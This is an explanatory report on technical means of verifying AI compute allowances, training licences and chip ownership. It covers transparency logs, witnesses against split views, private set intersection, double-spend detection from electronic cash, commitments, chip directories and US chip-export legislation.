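Suppose claim 7 is A's surrender of the same units, 1 to 600, for run 18. The operator can prove that claim 7 is in the log as easily as claim 3, and the consistency proofs still work because nobody has altered an existing entry. Laurie and colleagues rely on interested parties to notice a bad certificate.

Website owners have a reason to read public certificate logs, since a false certificate might let an impostor pose as them. The incentive to check a log of compute allowances is weaker, because a developer that has used one allowance twice will not report itself and no single company is obviously the victim. A regulator, or a rival that objects to the extra compute, would probably have to check the log.

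The operator can spare verifiers this reading by keeping a second hash tree as an index. Suppose an authority issues eight training licences, each good for one run. The index has one slot per licence, in a fixed order. Developers have used licences 2 and 7, so those slots contain the names of the runs. The other six contain the word "empty".

Provider X wants to know whether anyone has used licence 5. The operator supplies a proof of absence made up of three hashes, one for slot 6, one for slots 7 and 8, and one for slots 1 to 4. X hashes the word "empty" for slot 5 and combines the result with the hash of slot 6, then with the hash of slots 7 and 8, and finally with the hash of slots 1 to 4. If the final hash matches the signed root of the index, slot 5 is empty.

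When A uses the licence, the operator writes "run 17" in slot 5 and signs a new root. X can check the change with the same three hashes, which should give the old root when combined with "empty" in slot 5 and the new root when combined with "run 17". If the operator had also reset slot 2 to "empty" so that its licence could be reused, the second result would not match the new root.

A proof of absence goes out of date as soon as someone uses the licence. Providers X and Y might both ask about licence 5 on the same morning, receive the same valid proof, and start runs 17 and 18. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) discusses this gap between checking a fact and acting on it, and proposes shortening it by giving each piece of evidence an expiry time. A stricter solution for licences is for each provider to refuse to start until the operator proves that slot 5 has changed from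 "empty" to that provider's own run. Only one provider can receive this proof, as long as both see the same index.

Serial numbers may be so long that an index with a slot for every possible number could not fit on a disk, so the operator stores only the branches that contain a used number. This works because every empty branch of a given size has the same hash, which anyone can calculate in advance. ENC, an early draft protocol, combines the two kinds of tree, using one for the history of events and the other for proofs of presence and absence in the current state.

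### Split views

The proofs above leave the operator one way to cheat, which is to keep two logs. It can show provider X a log in which A used licence 5 for run 17, and provider Y a log in which A used it for run 18. Each log has its own signed roots and passes every consistency check. This is called a split view, or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that it can defeat the auditing they describe, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms deal with the problem.

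Readers can catch a split view by comparing the roots they have received. If X and Y hold different roots for a log of the same size, the operator's two signatures prove that it cheated. If their logs differ in size, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which it will be unable to produce. A root is only 32 bytes long, so the comparison takes little bandwidth and reveals no claims. But it works only if the readers talk to each other, and an operator could target two who are unlikely to, such as cloud providers in rival countries. By the time they compare roots, both runs may have finished.

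Witnesses can stop a split view earlier. A witness is an independent party that signs each new root after checking that the root is consistent with the last one it signed. Suppose a log has four witnesses, and providers accept a root only if three have signed it. Any two groups of three share at least two witnesses. If one of the four is dishonest, at least one honest witness is in both groups and will refuse to sign conflicting roots, so the operator can get enough signatures for only one version. The log can also keep running if one witness is offline.

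Let n be the number of witnesses and f the number that may be dishonest or unavailable. Providers can require at most n − f signatures, because otherwise f witnesses could stop the log by refusing to sign. Any two groups of n − f witnesses have at least n − 2f members in common, and this overlap must be larger than f to guarantee that it includes an honest witness. So n must be greater than 3f, which means that guarding against one bad witness takes four witnesses and guarding against two takes seven.

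A witness needs very little equipment, because it stores only its signing key and the last root. Finding independent witnesses would be harder. Four companies that depend on the same government might all sign whatever that government asked them to. If several states used the log, each would probably want at least one witness of its own.

### What Certificate Transparency has shown

Most practical experience with public logs comes from website certificates. A certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certification authority, that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. A browser trusts every authority on its list, so one careless authority can help an impostor pose as almost any site. According to the timeline of Certificate Transparency, the project that set up the public logs, an attacker used more than 500 fake certificates to intercept traffic from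 Iran. Google launched the first log in March 2013. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the first specification that June. The IETF classes the specification's version 2.0 as experimental.

Under this system, an authority sends each new certificate to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, and the website shows the timestamps to browsers. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they did not request. Platforms can stop trusting an authority that misbehaves. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* notes that all major platforms eventually did this to Symantec.

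A case that came to light in 2025 shows both the value and the limits of the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the certificate authority Fina CA issued twelve certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. They were for 1.1.1.1, an address that Cloudflare uses for a public internet service. Cloudflare found no evidence that attackers had exploited the certificates.

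Cloudflare learned of the rogue certificates from outsiders, about a year and a half after Fina CA issued the first one, although it sells this kind of monitoring and runs logs itself. "We failed three times", it said in a statement quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates that covered IP addresses, it had not filtered its alerts well enough to make them useful, and because they were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes the fix, which leaves out the certificates that Cloudflare manages so that customers hear only about unexpected ones. A regulator monitoring a compute log would similarly need its own list of the licences and allowances it had issued, so that software could pick out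 entries that did not match.

A second case concerns double issuance. An authority may announce a certificate in the logs before issuing it, and the two should then match. *Last Week's Let's Encrypt Downtime*, on the website of Andrew Ayer (agwa.name), whose company monitors the logs, describes a case where they did not. His monitor found an announcement and a certificate from the authority Let's Encrypt that shared a serial number but did not match, so an outsider could not rule out a second certificate with that number. Let's Encrypt had probably issued only one but could not prove it, so the rules required it to revoke the certificate and publish an incident report. Ayer defends this strictness because any exception would give a dishonest authority an excuse. A body that issues training licences could adopt the same rule and treat any such mismatch as double issuance unless it can prove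 otherwise.

Log operators have also made many mistakes. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases the operator signed a timestamp but never added the certificate, and in four it signed roots inconsistent with each other. Five more were outages of several days, and in another five the operator added certificates later than promised. Ayer traces six failures to unsuitable data storage and six to systems that accept entries first and add them to the tree afterwards. He attributes only one to a security compromise and does not list deliberate deceit as a cause.

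agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware error or a cosmic ray, made a log called Yeti 2022 unusable. Web users noticed nothing. Google's Chrome browser requires timestamps from several logs, so that no single failure does much damage. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, a notice to log operators, explains this policy and adds that Chrome treats nearly every kind of incident as intentional.

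A compute log could not copy this arrangement of several independent logs. It works for certificates because a certificate only has to appear in at least one log, but an allowance must not have been spent anywhere. If two logs accepted surrenders independently, A could surrender units 1 to 600 in one for run 17 and in the other for run 18, and both indexes would have shown the units as unspent. One log has to decide the order of surrenders, with exact copies elsewhere in case it fails. After a failure, the operator, the witnesses and the users would have to agree on the last good root before anyone could surrender more units.

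A log could grow too large if operators record too much detail. In *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025), DigiCert reports that one of its logs had reached 1.25 billion entries, more than it had ever tested, and recommends shutting it down. Ayer's company has a 51-terabyte database of every certificate log, according to agwa.name's *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*. Surrenders by a few dozen developers would never approach this scale, but receipts for chip-hours might. A million chips each producing one receipt an hour would generate 24 million entries a day and pass 1.25 billion in 53 days. Logging one daily summary per cluster would avoid the problem, but readers would see less detail.

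### Logs for other kinds of signed statement

The IETF has extended the idea to signed statements about products in general, under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Two of its main documents appeared on the IETF's standards track in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) defines the participants' roles, and *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz et al., 2026) defines the format of the receipts. The specification of the programming interface still needed revision in mid-June, according to the IETF's list of the group's documents, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*.

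In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement that names the issuer and the product. The log's operator checks the signature, applies its own registration policy, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which anyone with the operator's public key can check offline. The operator must add the statement before releasing the receipt. This rule would have prevented the six cases in Ayer's count where an operator promised to add a certificate and never did.

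Birkholz and colleagues allow different issuers to register conflicting statements about the same product, and they stress that registration proves only who made a statement. By default, a SCITT log would therefore accept both of A's surrenders. However, the operator may check each new statement against the current state of the log, so an authority could write a policy that rejects any surrender of a serial number already in the log. The policy must also be in the log, along with enough information for auditors to repeat the operator's checks. The result would be much like a central registry, except that outsiders could verify that the operator had followed its own rules.

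Some SCITT rules that suit software would need to be stricter for allowances. SCITT lets different users rely on different logs, so an allowance could be used twice, as with independent certificate logs. If somebody steals an operator's signing key, the operator can return the log to its state before the theft. In a compute log, this would make allowances surrendered since the theft look unspent, so developers would have to register those surrenders again from their receipts before the operator accepted new ones. The order of entries may also differ from the order in which issuers signed them, so the rules would have to say that the first entry in the log counts.

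Issuers can also keep a statement out of the log. Birkholz and colleagues advise users to accept only statements with a receipt from a log they trust. A cloud provider following this advice would refuse to start a run on an unlogged licence, but this would not constrain a developer that trains on its own chips. SCITT also lets issuers register the hash of a sensitive statement instead of its text, but if the hash conceals the serial number, readers cannot tell when that number is reused.

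Proposals for AI are at an earlier stage. The June list includes drafts on logging the actions of AI agents, refusals by AI systems, and permissions granted before an agent acts. The IETF group had not adopted any of these, and anyone may submit such a draft.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signed claims about how a developer trained and tested a model, each tied to the hash of the model's files. An organisation's software would check the claims, then allow, quarantine or block the model and record the decision. The proposal uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service, to sign the claims and does not include a design for its own public log. The short paper describes planned experiments and reports no results. Each organisation would run its own check, so two could accept the same single-use licence without noticing.

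Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest a standard, signed, machine-readable file that describes a model's risks to regulators in different countries. They distinguish integrity from truthfulness, because a signature shows that nobody has changed a reported test score since it was signed, but the developer may have chosen an easy test. They want independent auditors to repeat the tests on the same data. A log has the same limit as a signature, since it permanently records what a developer claimed and when, but not whether the claim was true.

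Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working prototype, although it governs the actions of AI agents and not the training of models. Before taking a risky action, such as deploying software, an agent must declare it. A central hub gives this request a random identifier. Independent services then check the necessary conditions and sign their findings together with the identifier, so the agent cannot use the evidence for a different request. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed policy and records its decision in a tamper-evident log. The same steps could apply to a training run, with an auditor signing for that run alone. The log would then let outsiders check that the hub had not approved the same request twice.

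Certificate Transparency is the only one of these systems with a long record of public use. SCITT is a published standard, but its use for compute allowances or training licences remains hypothetical.

### When a blockchain helps

A blockchain is also an append-only log, but many computers maintain it together and follow a fixed procedure to agree on the next batch of entries. If A sends the same 400 units to both B and C, the computers agree to put one transfer first and reject the other. This prevents double use without a trusted operator. If a log has an operator and witnesses, the witnesses can stop the operator from showing two versions of the log, but the operator still decides which entries go in and in what order, so it could refuse to record C's purchases.

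A log run jointly by several computers might matter to rival states that would not let each other, or any neutral body, run the registry. Each state could run one of the computers. The arithmetic is the same as for witnesses, so four states could still reach agreement if one cheated or disconnected, and seven could if two did. A system of this size would not need the heavy computation that secures Bitcoin, because the members would already know each other and could limit who took part.

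Within a single country, the case for having many computers agree on the log is weak. If a regulator issues the allowances, developers already have to trust it not to issue too many, and one operator with a public log and a few witnesses can keep the entries in order. Agreement among many computers also makes mistakes harder to undo. To return stolen allowances, a court would need the members to accept a correcting entry, whereas a registry operator can add one itself.

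Existing logs can make more limited use of a blockchain by writing their roots into it at regular intervals. One of the drafts on the IETF's list proposes using Bitcoin to prove when entries existed. Anyone who looks at the blockchain sees the same roots, which makes a split view harder to hide, and each root is a single hash, however many entries the log contains. Readers would still have to check that the operator had published only one root for each interval, because an operator that published two could show each provider the root that matched the version of the log it had been given.

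Agreement on the order of log entries does not establish that a record matches a real chip or model. If a leasing company registers one rack under two serial numbers and sells each registration to a different developer, every computer in the network will accept both sales. Preventing this would require someone to inspect the rack, or chips with identities that the leasing company could not duplicate.

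## Comparing confidential registries for duplicates

Rival governments may refuse to put their registries in a public log, where anyone could see who holds what. Suppose countries X and Y both issue compute allowances to data-centre operators, and each keeps a secret list of the racks covered. The two governments want to know whether any rack is on both lists without revealing the rest of their lists to each other. Two cloud providers looking for a reused training licence have the same problem, as do two lenders who suspect that a borrower has pledged the same rack to both.

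X could hash its serial numbers and send the hashes to Y, which would compare them with hashes of its own serial numbers. Although Y can't reverse a hash, it could hash every possible serial number and look up each hash it received, which would reveal X's entire list. If serial numbers have nine digits, there are only a billion possibilities, and a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can hash them all in 100 seconds.

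A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so only someone with the key can reproduce the result. If X and Y share a key, outsiders can no longer work out the numbers behind the hashes, but Y can still hash all billion possible numbers and match the results against X's hashes. The comparison therefore needs a key that neither country holds on its own.

### Two lists of four racks

The two countries can create such a key if each masks every item with its own secret, using a calculation that gives the same result whichever mask is applied first. Raising a number to a power works, because (h^3)^5 and (h^5)^3 both equal h^15. In the small example below, a public formula turns each three-digit serial number into a number below 23. A country then masks that number by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by 23. X's secret power is 3 and Y's is 5.

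| List | Rack | Hash | Masked by the list's owner | Masked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 104 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| X | 217 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| X | 350 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| X | 482 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Y | 139 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Y | 217 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Y | 366 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Y | 501 | 13 | 4 | 18 |

1. X masks its hashes and sends 8, 4, 18 and 9 to Y.
2. Y masks these again and returns 16, 12, 3 and 8 in the same order. It also sends its own hashes, masked once: 16, 13, 8 and 4.
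3. X masks Y's four numbers again and gets 2, 12, 6 and 18.
4. X compares the two sets of doubly masked numbers. Only 12 appears in both, and it came second in the list Y returned, so rack 217 is on both lists.

The 8 and the 4 that appear in both singly masked lists are not evidence of duplicates, because different secrets produced them. Y can hash every possible serial number, but it cannot reproduce the numbers X sent without knowing X's power. With a divisor as small as 23, Y could find that power by trying every possible one. Real systems use numbers so large that such a search is infeasible.

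Cryptographers call this kind of comparison private set intersection. *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines its goal as finding the items two lists share while revealing nothing else except the lengths of the lists. If Y shuffles X's masked numbers before returning them, X learns that there is one match but not which rack it concerns. With or without shuffling, only X sees the result, so Y has to trust X's report or repeat the exercise with the roles reversed.

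### Lists of a million chips

The method above is slow because it raises numbers to large powers. According to Ling and colleagues, modern versions take tens of seconds to compare two lists of about a million items. Their own protocol replaces most of these calculations with hashes.

Suppose this time that Y will learn the result. Y creates 80 pairs of random keys. X picks one key from each pair through a procedure called oblivious transfer, which prevents Y from learning which key X took and X from learning the other. Y then hashes each rack on its list with both keys of every pair and keeps one bit from each hash. If the first key of a pair gives 1 for rack 217 and the second gives 0, for example, Y records in a special table that the two bits differ. A lookup in this table returns the right record for a rack on Y's list and random bits for any other rack. The records also look random to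 X, so X cannot tell which racks Y put in the table.

X hashes rack 217 with the key it holds. If it holds the first key, it gets 1. If it holds the second, it gets 0, sees from the table that the two bits differ, and changes its bit to 1. Either way, X ends up with the bit from Y's first key. After 80 pairs of keys, X has the same 80-bit string that Y can calculate from the first key in each pair. X sends Y a further hash of this string, and Y checks whether it matches any of its own hashes. If each list has a million items, the chance of any false match is about one in a trillion.

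On a laptop, Ling and colleagues compared two lists of 1,048,576 items in 0.74 seconds over a fast local network. Over a 100-megabit connection, the comparison took 3.3 seconds and used 30 megabytes of traffic. Comparing two lists of 16.8 million items took 14.4 seconds on the local network. Raghuraman and Rindal had already reported 0.37 seconds for a million items in *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* (2022), though figures from separate tests are hard to compare. Either speed would be ample for AI hardware, since the nearly 880,000 chips that the United States had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 would fit on a list of a million.

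Protecting each side against a partner who departs from the procedure adds little time to the basic comparison, which took 0.76 seconds with that protection. Ling and colleagues also built versions that reveal only the number of matches, or only the sum of a quantity attached to them, such as the total chip-hours of the racks that appear on both lists. These versions are secure only if both sides follow the procedure, which rival states might not be willing to assume about each other.

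### One-time tags

Comparing lists in pairs becomes awkward as the number of registries grows. Ten registries would need 45 comparisons, repeated whenever the lists changed. One-time tags let everyone check a single public list instead.

The best-known design comes from digital currency. *Zerocash*, by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, describes a system in which the user who creates a coin picks a secret serial number and publishes a commitment to it, which is a string that hides the number but prevents the user from later substituting another. To spend the coin, the user reveals the serial number, which acts as the tag, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it belongs to one of the published commitments. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. If the tag has appeared before, the network rejects the payment. Otherwise the network accepts it,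 and nobody can tell which commitment the spender has used.

An authority could issue compute allowances this way. Suppose developer A holds one of 50 allowances and uses it for a run at a cloud provider. The provider knows who A is, because A is its customer, and adds the allowance's tag to the public list. A rival who reads the list learns that somebody has used an allowance. If A takes the same allowance to a second provider, its tag matches the one on the list and the second provider refuses the run.

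Sales need another safeguard, because a seller who knew the tag could see when the buyer used it, or spend the allowance first. In the full design, the tag depends on both the current holder's secret key and a random number stored with the coin, so the seller cannot calculate it. *Bridging Sapling* (2022) describes the same arrangement in Zcash, a working currency built on Zerocash, where the tag is called a nullifier.

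Ben-Sasson and colleagues report that a payment takes up less than a kilobyte and can be checked in under 6 milliseconds. Their system needs a trusted party to generate its public parameters once. If that party cheats, users keep their privacy but the proofs become unreliable, so in an allowance scheme someone might be able to forge allowances without the authority noticing. The privacy also prevents honest inspectors from tracing a run to its allowance, as they could in a central registry, unless the developer opens its records.

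### Electronic cash that names the double spender

Zerocash blocks the second payment without identifying the cheat, whereas an earlier design lets the payment go through and identifies the cheat afterwards. Chaum, Fiat and Naor first presented that design at a conference in 1988 and published it in *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (1990). They asked what would stop somebody from copying an electronic coin and spending the copies at different shops. Calling the bank before every sale was one answer, but they considered it "rather expensive", so they designed a coin that a shop can accept without calling.

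The customer, Alice, splits her account number into two halves and hides both in the coin. Suppose the account number is 1010 in binary. Alice picks a random string, say 0110, and combines it with the account number using XOR, which writes 1 where two strings differ and 0 where they agree. The result is 1100. The two halves are 0110 and 1100. Each looks random on its own, but combining them with XOR gives back 1010.

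A coin contains many such pairs, each made with a different random string. When Alice pays Bob, he chooses one half of each pair at random and she has to reveal it. Bob learns nothing about her account, because he never sees both halves of a pair. If she spends the coin again at Charlie's shop, Charlie makes his own random choices. With 20 pairs, the chance that he picks exactly the same halves as Bob is about one in a million. Otherwise, when the shops deposit the coin, the bank receives both halves of at least one pair and can read Alice's account number.

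The bank also has to sign the coin without being able to recognise it later, and make sure that Alice has hidden her real account number inside. Alice disguises 40 pairs by multiplying each one by a random factor. The bank picks 20 for her to open, checks them and signs the other 20 unseen. She then divides out the random factors, leaving a signed coin that the bank has never seen. Finney's *Detecting Double Spending* explains why faking the account number seldom works. If Alice fakes only a few pairs, the genuine ones will probably expose her when she spends twice, and if she fakes many, the bank will probably pick one of them to check.

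Two kinds of fraud remained, and both could arise with compute allowances. First, Alice could tell Charlie exactly what she had shown Bob, so that both shops deposited identical records and the bank knew that one of them was lying but not which. Chaum and colleagues prevent this by giving each shop its own fixed pattern of choices, which differs from every other shop's in many places. Second, the bank could frame Alice by inventing a second payment. To prevent this, Alice signs her part of each coin, so the bank cannot manufacture the evidence. A developer accused by a foreign authority would want the same protection.

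The paper also describes untraceable cheques, which a customer can spend for any amount up to a limit and then return for a refund of the unspent amount. A developer whose run turned out smaller than planned could recover unused compute in the same way. However, the authors concede that the customer has a good chance of cheating on the refund, and they suggest penalties to make attempts unprofitable.

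Later versions keep the basic idea. In the scheme from *Compact and Divisible E-Cash with Threshold Issuance* (2023), an authority combines data from two payments with the same serial number. In the divisible version, the authority then has to test each user's public key in turn, which is a disadvantage for a currency with millions of users but would take very little time with a few dozen AI developers.

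Checking a compute allowance before a run starts is more worthwhile than checking an electronic coin before a sale was in 1988. A shop makes many small sales and cannot keep customers waiting, whereas a cloud provider can wait an hour for a registry's answer before a run that lasts weeks. Detecting a double claim afterwards also relies on someone being able to compensate for the loss. In Finney's account, the bank honours the second payment and sues Alice, but no lawsuit would undo a second training run. Later detection is still useful where providers cannot reach a shared registry, for example in two rival states that exchange records only once a month.

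### One run reported to two authorities

A useful check must not flag a run that a developer lawfully reports to two authorities. *Rate-Limiting Nullifier (RLN)* (curryrasul, 2023) describes a protocol for limiting spam in anonymous chats that offers a solution. Each message a user sends reveals one point on a straight line that contains the user's secret key. Two different points are enough to determine the line, which reveals the key.

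Suppose A's line for one allowance is y = 5x + 42. The 42 is A's secret, and the 5 comes from hashing the secret with the allowance's identifier. A hash turns the name of each run into a value of x. Run 17 gives x = 3, so A reports the point (3, 57). If A reports run 17 to a second authority, it sends (3, 57) again, and the two authorities together know no more than each did alone. If A claims the same allowance for run 18, which gives x = 8, it must send (8, 82). Anyone with both points can calculate the slope, (82 − 57) / (8 − 3) = 5, and then the secret, 57 − 5 × 3 = 42. The real protocol does this arithmetic with remainders of a very large number. It also adds a tag that shows which points belong to the same line, and a zero-knowledge proof that each point is genuine. The proof takes about a second to produce. Users pay a deposit when they join, and anyone who recovers a user's secret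 can claim that user's deposit.

The two authorities would have to use the same name for each run. If one recorded "run 17" and the other "Run-17", the hashes would differ and an honest developer would reveal its secret. curryrasul describes a related danger for people who use one secret in two applications, and avoids it by giving each application its own identifier. Registries for separate schemes would likewise need different identifiers, but registries that share a pool of allowances would need a common one, because otherwise a reused allowance would produce two unrelated tags.

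Developers might also share an allowance. Gürel, Şen and Yayla (2026) extend the protocol to groups with one budget and one deposit, so that no single member can spend from the budget.

Private set intersection can separate lawful reports from double claims by counting matches in two ways. Suppose two authorities list single-run licences, and five licence numbers appear on both lists. The authorities then compare entries that combine each licence number with its run, and find four matches. One licence must therefore be covering two different runs, while each of the other four was reported to both authorities for the same run.

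### Checking a total without seeing its parts

A regulator may want to confirm that A's runs stayed within its allowance without learning the size of each run. Some commitments can be multiplied to give a commitment to the sum of the hidden amounts. In this small example, A commits to a number of units by computing 2^units × 3^random, again keeping the remainder after division by 23. A chooses a new random number for each run.

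| Run | Units | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 13 |

A publishes the three commitments, 4, 16 and 2, and reveals only the two totals, 9 and 8. The regulator multiplies the commitments and gets 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. It then calculates 2^9 × 3^8, which also leaves 13, so the three hidden amounts add up to 9. The random numbers stop the regulator from finding each amount by trying every possibility, as Y did with the hashed serial numbers.

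The example is too small to be secure. Since 2^8 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, A could rewrite the powers of 3 as powers of 2 and claim that run 1 used only two units, because 2^2 is also 4. Real systems use very large numbers and choose the two bases so that nobody knows which power of one gives the other.

Negative amounts would also defeat the check. If A's allowance were 5 units, A could invent a fourth run of −4 units to bring the total down from 9 to 5. A must therefore prove in zero knowledge that every amount lies between zero and some maximum. It can do this by committing separately to each binary digit of the amount. For 5, which is 101 in binary, A commits to 1, 0 and 1 and proves that each hidden digit is either 0 or 1. The regulator combines the three commitments with weights of 4, 2 and 1 and checks that the result matches the commitment to the whole amount. A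 run of −4 units would fail this check because such digits can't add up to a negative number.

Zerocash uses a general zero-knowledge proof for the same purpose. When a user splits a coin, the proof shows that the new values add up to the old one, and the user may make part of the value public. A developer with a hidden holding of 1,000 units could openly surrender 600 and prove that it had kept exactly the rest, without revealing the remaining amount. Two countries that adjust their caps after a trade could show that one deducted what the other added while keeping the amount secret.

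A correct total proves only that the numbers A entered add up. It doesn't show whether run 1 really used three units, which depends on what the chips did. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle cover the AI computation itself, but they take far more time and computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found none that offers such proofs even for running a finished model. For the largest models, it estimates that the extra time and computation are orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable.

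### Missing items, guesses and innocent matches

Private set intersection compares whatever lists the two sides supply. If Y leaves rack 217 off its list, X finds no match and has no sign of a problem. The method therefore works best when the same company could cheat both list-keepers, and worst when one of them is helping it to cheat. Each side can make omissions riskier by giving the other the signed root of a hash tree of its list before the comparison. If an inspector later finds that Y had covered rack 217, Y cannot claim that the rack was on its list. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared compute as a separate problem from false declarations, and suggest ways to find it, including whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

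A dishonest party can also add items to its list. Y could add guessed serial numbers to find out which racks X has covered. A very large number of guesses would make the list noticeably long, but Y could keep the length the same by replacing real items with guesses. Ling and colleagues also discuss a receiver that slips in more items than it declared. Their protocol makes this harder by using a fresh random value that the receiver cannot prepare for. They reject a time limit, which others had proposed, because nobody can say what the limit should be. Allowances could have long random serial numbers that nobody could guess, but a rack's number comes from its manufacturer and may be guessable. Even honest lists reveal something if the parties compare them often, since a match that appears the day after X adds one rack shows which rack it added.

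A match may also have a legitimate explanation. Rack 217 may have moved from X to Y in March, or one list may name its owner and the other its tenant. Adding the month and the type of claim to each entry removes many such matches, but each added detail makes it more likely that a difference in spelling will hide a real duplicate. The two governments would still have to open their records on rack 217 to decide who was at fault.

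Outside AI, Ling and colleagues name Google, Meta, Signal and Apple as contributors to research on private joint computation, and give the example of an advertiser that wants to know how much people spent after seeing its advertisements. A poster by Rindal describes a use closer to double claims, comparing two voter registers to find people registered in both. For AI, Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many verification technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and called for pilot programmes such as voluntary commitments by companies. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the tools it surveys as "hypothetical and speculative". A pilot for comparing registries could be small. Two cloud providers could each make up a list of test licences, with a few duplicates planted across the two lists, and see how many the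 comparison found.

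## One identity and one owner for each AI chip

Comparing registries will not catch a rack that has two serial numbers, so someone has to link each number to one physical machine and maintain that link as the machine moves, changes owners and wears out.

### A directory that starts at the factory

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a "chip owner directory" that names the owner of every specialised AI chip. A group of governments would keep the directory as part of a larger plan for checking that big training runs follow the rules.

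The count would begin at the factory because few factories can make these chips, fewer than two dozen worldwide by Shavit's 2023 estimate. Governments could film the key machines continuously, much as inspectors monitor the production of nuclear fuel. A secret factory would be hard to equip because it would need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and governments could track sales of those machines.

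Factories produce wafers, silicon discs that each hold many chips. Other plants, which are more numerous and more scattered, cut up the wafers and package the chips. Shavit therefore wants secure transport between all the steps, with each company answerable for what it received. If a shipment arrives short, the last holder has to explain the shortfall. When a chip reaches its final owner, the directory's operator records its unique identifier under that owner's name.

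Suppose the packaging plants finish 100,000 chips in a month. The directory lists 90,000 with owners, 9,400 in transit and 500 scrapped, which leaves 100 missing. The custody records show whom to ask about them. The scrapped chips need checking too, because a plant could record a working chip as faulty and sell it.

Owners would have to report later sales, damage and losses. A sale needs the same safeguards as a transfer of allowances. A company that reports 5,000 chips destroyed may have sold them, so Shavit proposes that the governments investigate whenever one owner loses a large number. The directory should keep a lost chip's identifier and mark it as lost, so that nobody can register the chip again as new.

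Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Five sets of records would therefore cover most of this computing power. Recording the rest would probably take more work, though Shavit would exempt the few chips that individuals buy.

Chips already in use are a bigger obstacle. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of them and that governments might not be able to find them all. The total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on company reports, analysts and the press, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. These estimates are too imprecise to reveal that an owner had left a tenth of its chips out of a new directory.

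### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling, contains the closest thing to a chip directory in pending US legislation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the original bill, the department could require licence holders to supply this information. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. The record would cover only exports, so it would omit chips installed in the United States.

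The text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves as the three options. According to Rehman, the department would choose among them, and one would be enough.

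The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days instead of a year. Under the March version, the department would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more in which it could require them. Rehman calculates that the stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. The House committee had backed it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed to include it, with few changes, in the final version of the defence bill. Congress still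 had to vote on that version, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### Replicas with moved labels

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a criminal case that a federal court in Manhattan unsealed in March 2026. The department alleges that three people conspired to send servers containing restricted AI chips to China without a licence. A company in Southeast Asia bought a total of about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, purportedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted servers to China and used non-working replicas in their place during inspections, some with serial-number labels that had been moved onto them. The department values the servers diverted during a few weeks in spring 2025 at no less than $510 million.

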